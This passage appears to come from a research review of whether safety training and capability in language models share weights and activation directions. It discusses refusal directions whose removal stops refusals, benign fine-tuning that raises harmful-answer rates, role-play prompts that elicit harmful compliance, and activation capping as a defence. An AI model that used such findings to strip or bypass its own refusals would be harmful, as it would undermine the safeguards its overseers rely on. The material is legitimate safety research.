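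The researchers also tested the directions as a filter. They fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the resulting change that lay along the top directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did maths performance. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness by about the same amount and lowered maths performance less. SafeLoRA and SafeMERGE use a similar alignment difference to decide which changes to undo, so this result casts doubt on that method of selection.

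### What overlap between updates measures

Ponkshe and colleagues then compared whole updates with one another. They took the main directions of two updates as the columns of matrices Q₁ and Q₂, and calculated

overlap = (sum of the squared entries of Q₁ᵀ × Q₂) / (number of directions in the smaller set)

Each entry is the cosine of the angle between a direction from one update and a direction from the other. The overlap is 0 if the two sets are perpendicular and 1 if the larger set contains the smaller. Two single directions 60° apart have an overlap of 0.25. By chance alone, random sets of 100 and 200 directions in a 2,000-dimensional space have an average overlap of 0.10.

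Every pair of updates overlapped more than chance would predict. In the models their developers had aligned, the maths update overlapped most with the harmful one. The researchers also safety-tuned pretrained models themselves, using answers marked as safe. In these, the maths update overlapped most with the safety update, and the harmful update overlapped with it much less. This is the study's best evidence for shared structure, because learning safe answers and learning maths changed similar parts of the network.

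However, the measure squares the cosines and so discards their signs, a problem it shares with the tax rate in Young's angle-based theory. Safety training and maths training could push the weights opposite ways along the same directions and still show a high overlap. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the harmful update with the reverse of the alignment update, reasoning that undoing alignment is a kind of harm. The reversal doesn't change the result, because an update and its exact opposite have the same overlap with any other update.

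The starting models' test scores are better evidence about the sign. Maths is the GSM8K score, and harm is the rating from 1 to 5.

| Model | Pretrained | Safety-tuned only | Aligned by its developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, maths | 2.6% | 3.2% | 13% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, harm | 4.13 | 3.41 | 2.80 |
| Llama-2-7B, maths | 5.3% | 2.4% | 20% |
| Llama-2-7B, harm | 4.27 | 3.54 | 1.74 |

Full alignment, which includes instruction training, made both models much safer and better at maths. Training on safe answers alone made them somewhat safer. Their maths scores stayed close to zero, and Llama-2's fell by more than half. The safety update shared directions with the maths update but did not make either model noticeably better at maths.

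General instruction following could explain the overlap. A pretrained model has to learn to answer a question and stop, whether the examples are about maths or safety. The answers marked as safe included ordinary helpful ones as well as refusals, so the safety update probably included a good deal of instruction following. The overlap also appeared when the researchers used DPO for the safety training, so it does not depend on one training method, but both methods teach a model to answer questions.

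### Refusal directions and safety-critical weights

Other researchers seemed to have located safety much more precisely. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues computed a refusal direction as the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. According to Ponkshe and colleagues' summary, removing this direction stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

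This can be reconciled with another of Ponkshe and colleagues' results, which seems to conflict with it. They recorded activations for maths problems and for two collections of harmful prompts, with 5,000 prompts in each. The activations for the two harmful collections did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for the maths problems. But they measured overlap between the directions in which activations vary most, and a direction can account for very little of that variation and still control whether the model refuses. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that refusal directions work in a particular model, and dispute only that such directions form a fixed safety region that stays separate from other abilities as training continues.

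If one direction can turn refusal on and off, at least the last step of refusing is fairly separate from the rest of the model. Recognizing that a request is harmful comes earlier and requires competence. A model that can't identify nerve agents can't reliably refuse to help make one. Safety depends on ability in this case, which gives no reason to expect more safety training to improve ability.

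Wei and colleagues (2024) scored each of a model's weights by its importance to refusing harmful requests. They used two methods developed for shrinking networks. SNIP bases the score on how the weight affects the model's loss, and Wanda on how it affects the model's output. They counted the top few percent of weights as safety-critical. They then scored the same weights on ordinary requests and removed the top scorers from the safety-critical set, which left the weights that seem to matter only for safety.

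Removing safety-critical weights weakened refusals. Freezing them during later fine-tuning did not protect the model, which suggests that fine-tuning can still make a model less safe by changing other weights. Two later groups found that freezing did help when they froze neurons and whole layers.

### Whether different datasets find the same safety weights

If a model has a distinct safety region, different collections of harmful requests should point to the same region. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, ran four methods for locating this region, each on ten datasets. They measured agreement by dividing the number of parts found with all ten datasets by the number found with at least one. The table gives the range across models and settings, before and after they removed the parts that also mattered for ordinary requests.

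| Method | What it selects | Agreement | Agreement without ordinary-use parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Weights in a LoRA update | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

SNIP and Wanda count as one method here. The researchers could not identify a unique set of layers with the fourth method, SafeLayer. They concluded that a well-defined safety region may not exist, or that current methods cannot find it.

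Requiring agreement among ten datasets is a very strict test, though. Suppose that 80% of each region is common to all ten and the other 20% appears in no other region. The agreement is then 0.8 / (0.8 + 10 × 0.2), or 0.29, about the lowest value for SNIP. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost nothing in common. These results are compatible with a large stable core and other parts that depend on the dataset.

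The researchers removed the same ordinary-use parts from every region, so the drop in agreement in the last column means that the core contained a higher proportion of them than the rest did. For Llama-2-7B with SafeNeuron, agreement fell from 0.62 to 0.16, so at least 74% (1 − 0.16/0.62) of the neurons common to all ten regions must also matter for ordinary requests. For the other three models tested with SafeNeuron, the minimum is between 67% and 71%.

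This is strong evidence that safety and general ability overlap. But a neuron that helps a model parse any sentence would be important for both harmful and harmless requests. The method can't distinguish such neurons from ones that make a model both careful and competent.

What remained after removing the ordinary-use parts depended on the source of the prompts. In one test with Llama-3-8B, nine of the ten datasets came from the same source. Agreement fell by 3.3% when the last dataset added was from that source, and by 23.7% when it was the one from elsewhere.

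### Cases in which safety and ability move separately

Zhu and colleagues measured a signed relationship between reasoning and safety, which is closer to the kind of evidence required for the shared-structure hypothesis. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 harmless reasoning examples. The rate of harmful answers rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7-billion-parameter model, while GPQA scores changed by less than three points.

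They then compared two directions in the original models' activations, one from wrong solutions to correct ones and the other from complying with harmful requests to refusing them. From the early-to-middle layers onward, the two directions pointed slightly away from each other, with an average cosine of about 0.13 in magnitude. A cosine of −0.13 corresponds to an angle of 97°, just past the point at which safety training starts to reduce ability in Young's theory.

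The reasoning direction may not measure only reasoning. The correct solutions were reference answers and the wrong ones were written by the model, so the direction also reflects differences in style. The loss of safety did not appear in this form in two 14-billion-parameter runs or in the Gemma and Ministral models that Zhu and colleagues tried. Still, if good reasoning and refusal strengthened each other, the cosine should have been positive.

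A simple classifier reading the fine-tuned models' activations could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy. A second classifier, which predicted whether the model would refuse, did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. These results suggest that recognizing harm and deciding to refuse depend on partly different features. Zhu and colleagues go further, interpreting them to mean that the models recognize harmful requests but no longer act on that recognition. That overstates the change, since the models gave harmful answers to only 20–25% of the requests.

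To fix this, they penalized movement along the safety direction during reasoning training, which kept the model close to its aligned starting point in that direction but left it free to move in others. This restored safety and preserved reasoning scores, as expected if safety and reasoning ability are largely separable.

Safety can also change a lot while ability stays the same. In preventative steering, researchers add the direction for an unwanted trait to a model's activations during fine-tuning, so that training moves the weights less in that direction. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), steering against hallucination lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 39–85 points in three models, while MMLU scores barely changed. This link between hallucination and harm is an example of structure shared by two kinds of good behavior, rather than by safety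 and competence. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes a training method that taught refusals while leaving activations on 300 ordinary prompts almost unchanged, though the comparison used a two-dimensional projection, which could hide small differences.

### Keeping activations in the assistant's usual range

Lu and colleagues' intervention came closest to holding a model near an aligned reference. They defined the Assistant Axis as a model's average activation when it answers as itself minus its average activation when it plays other roles. Their method, which they call activation capping, sets a minimum value along this axis and moves the activations back toward the assistant end when they fall below it during a conversation.

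Let h be the activations at one layer, v the axis scaled to length 1, and h·v the position of h along the axis. With a threshold τ, the rule is

new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Suppose τ is 5. If h·v is 8, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If h·v is 3, the minimum is −2, so the rule adds 2 × v. Lambert shows that this raises the position exactly to the threshold. The components perpendicular to the axis stay the same.

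To choose τ, Lu and colleagues measured the positions of 912,000 answers, some from the default assistant and some from role-play. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and found the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. The 25th percentile was also close to the average position of the assistant's ordinary answers, so the rule probably adjusts many of those too. They applied the rule to every token, in 8 of the 64 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B.

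The safety test used 1,100 prompts that tell the model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. The table's figures come from *Assistants That Assist Consistently*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

| Test | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 83% → 41% | 65% → 33% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 81% → 83% | Maintained |
| EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence) | Maintained | 83.1% → 84.1% |
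| IFEval (following instructions) | Maintained | Maintained |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | Maintained | Maintained |

Harmful answers fell by about half. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, also reports a reduction of roughly 50%, but the paper reports nearly 60%.

The unmodified model is both the reference and the unconstrained baseline, so a gain in ability can't just be recovery from damaging training. But the gains are too small to establish a negative tax. The GSM8K test used 1,000 problems, so the difference between two independent scores of about 82% has a standard error of 1.7 points. Lu and colleagues also chose the threshold and layers based on results from these same tests. In a related experiment, just changing the software used to run the models lowered scores by 2–3%.

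The results also don't suggest that a more assistant-like model is more capable. If it were, stricter thresholds should have raised the benchmark scores, but they gave a worse balance overall. Anthropic warns that constantly steering a model toward the assistant end could reduce its abilities.

The axis is also an imperfect measure of safety. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, but distance from that end correlated only moderately with harm (0.39–0.52). Qwen was about as far from the assistant when playing an angel as when playing a demon, but it was more harmful as the demon. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds set in English do not transfer to other languages.

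Standard benchmarks may be poorly suited to detecting a gain. Lu and colleagues found that coding and practical questions kept models close to the assistant persona, so there is little drift to correct on a maths test. Models drifted most in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about AI consciousness. A better test would be to pose a maths question at the end of such a conversation, with and without capping. If capping raised accuracy there, and shifting the activations by the same amount in a random direction did not, that would be good evidence that the assistant persona supports competence.

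### An intervention that would separate the explanations

Overlap between safety and competence could mean that each supports the other, that they compete for the same features, or that both rely on general instruction following. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need to change a model's safety while keeping its instruction following constant.

Researchers could start by training two copies of a pretrained model on the same ordinary instructions. One copy would also train on examples of refusing dangerous requests and admitting uncertainty, and the other on the same number of additional ordinary conversations. Subtracting the second copy's weights from the first's would cancel out most of the instruction training and leave a safety-only update.

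Researchers could then add this update to the second copy in increasing amounts and measure the copy's maths score at each step. A random update of the same size would be the control. Researchers could also split the safety-only update into the part that lies along the main directions of a maths update and the part that doesn't, and add each separately.

| Source of the overlap | Adding the whole safety-only update | Adding only the part shared with maths |
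|---|---|---|
| Safety supports competence | Maths improves | Most of the improvement remains |
| Safety and competence compete | Maths gets worse | Most of the loss remains |
| General instruction following | Maths barely changes | Maths barely changes |

A classifier like the one Zhu and colleagues used could check whether the model's ability to recognize harm had changed as well.

An easier first test could use the safety and ability gradients that Sun, Zhang and colleagues already calculate for their projection method. Recording the signed cosine between the safety gradient and each ability gradient would show whether a small step toward safety would help or harm that ability at that moment.

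If their maths scores were equal, the two copies could also serve as the matched pair of references that the swap experiment needs.
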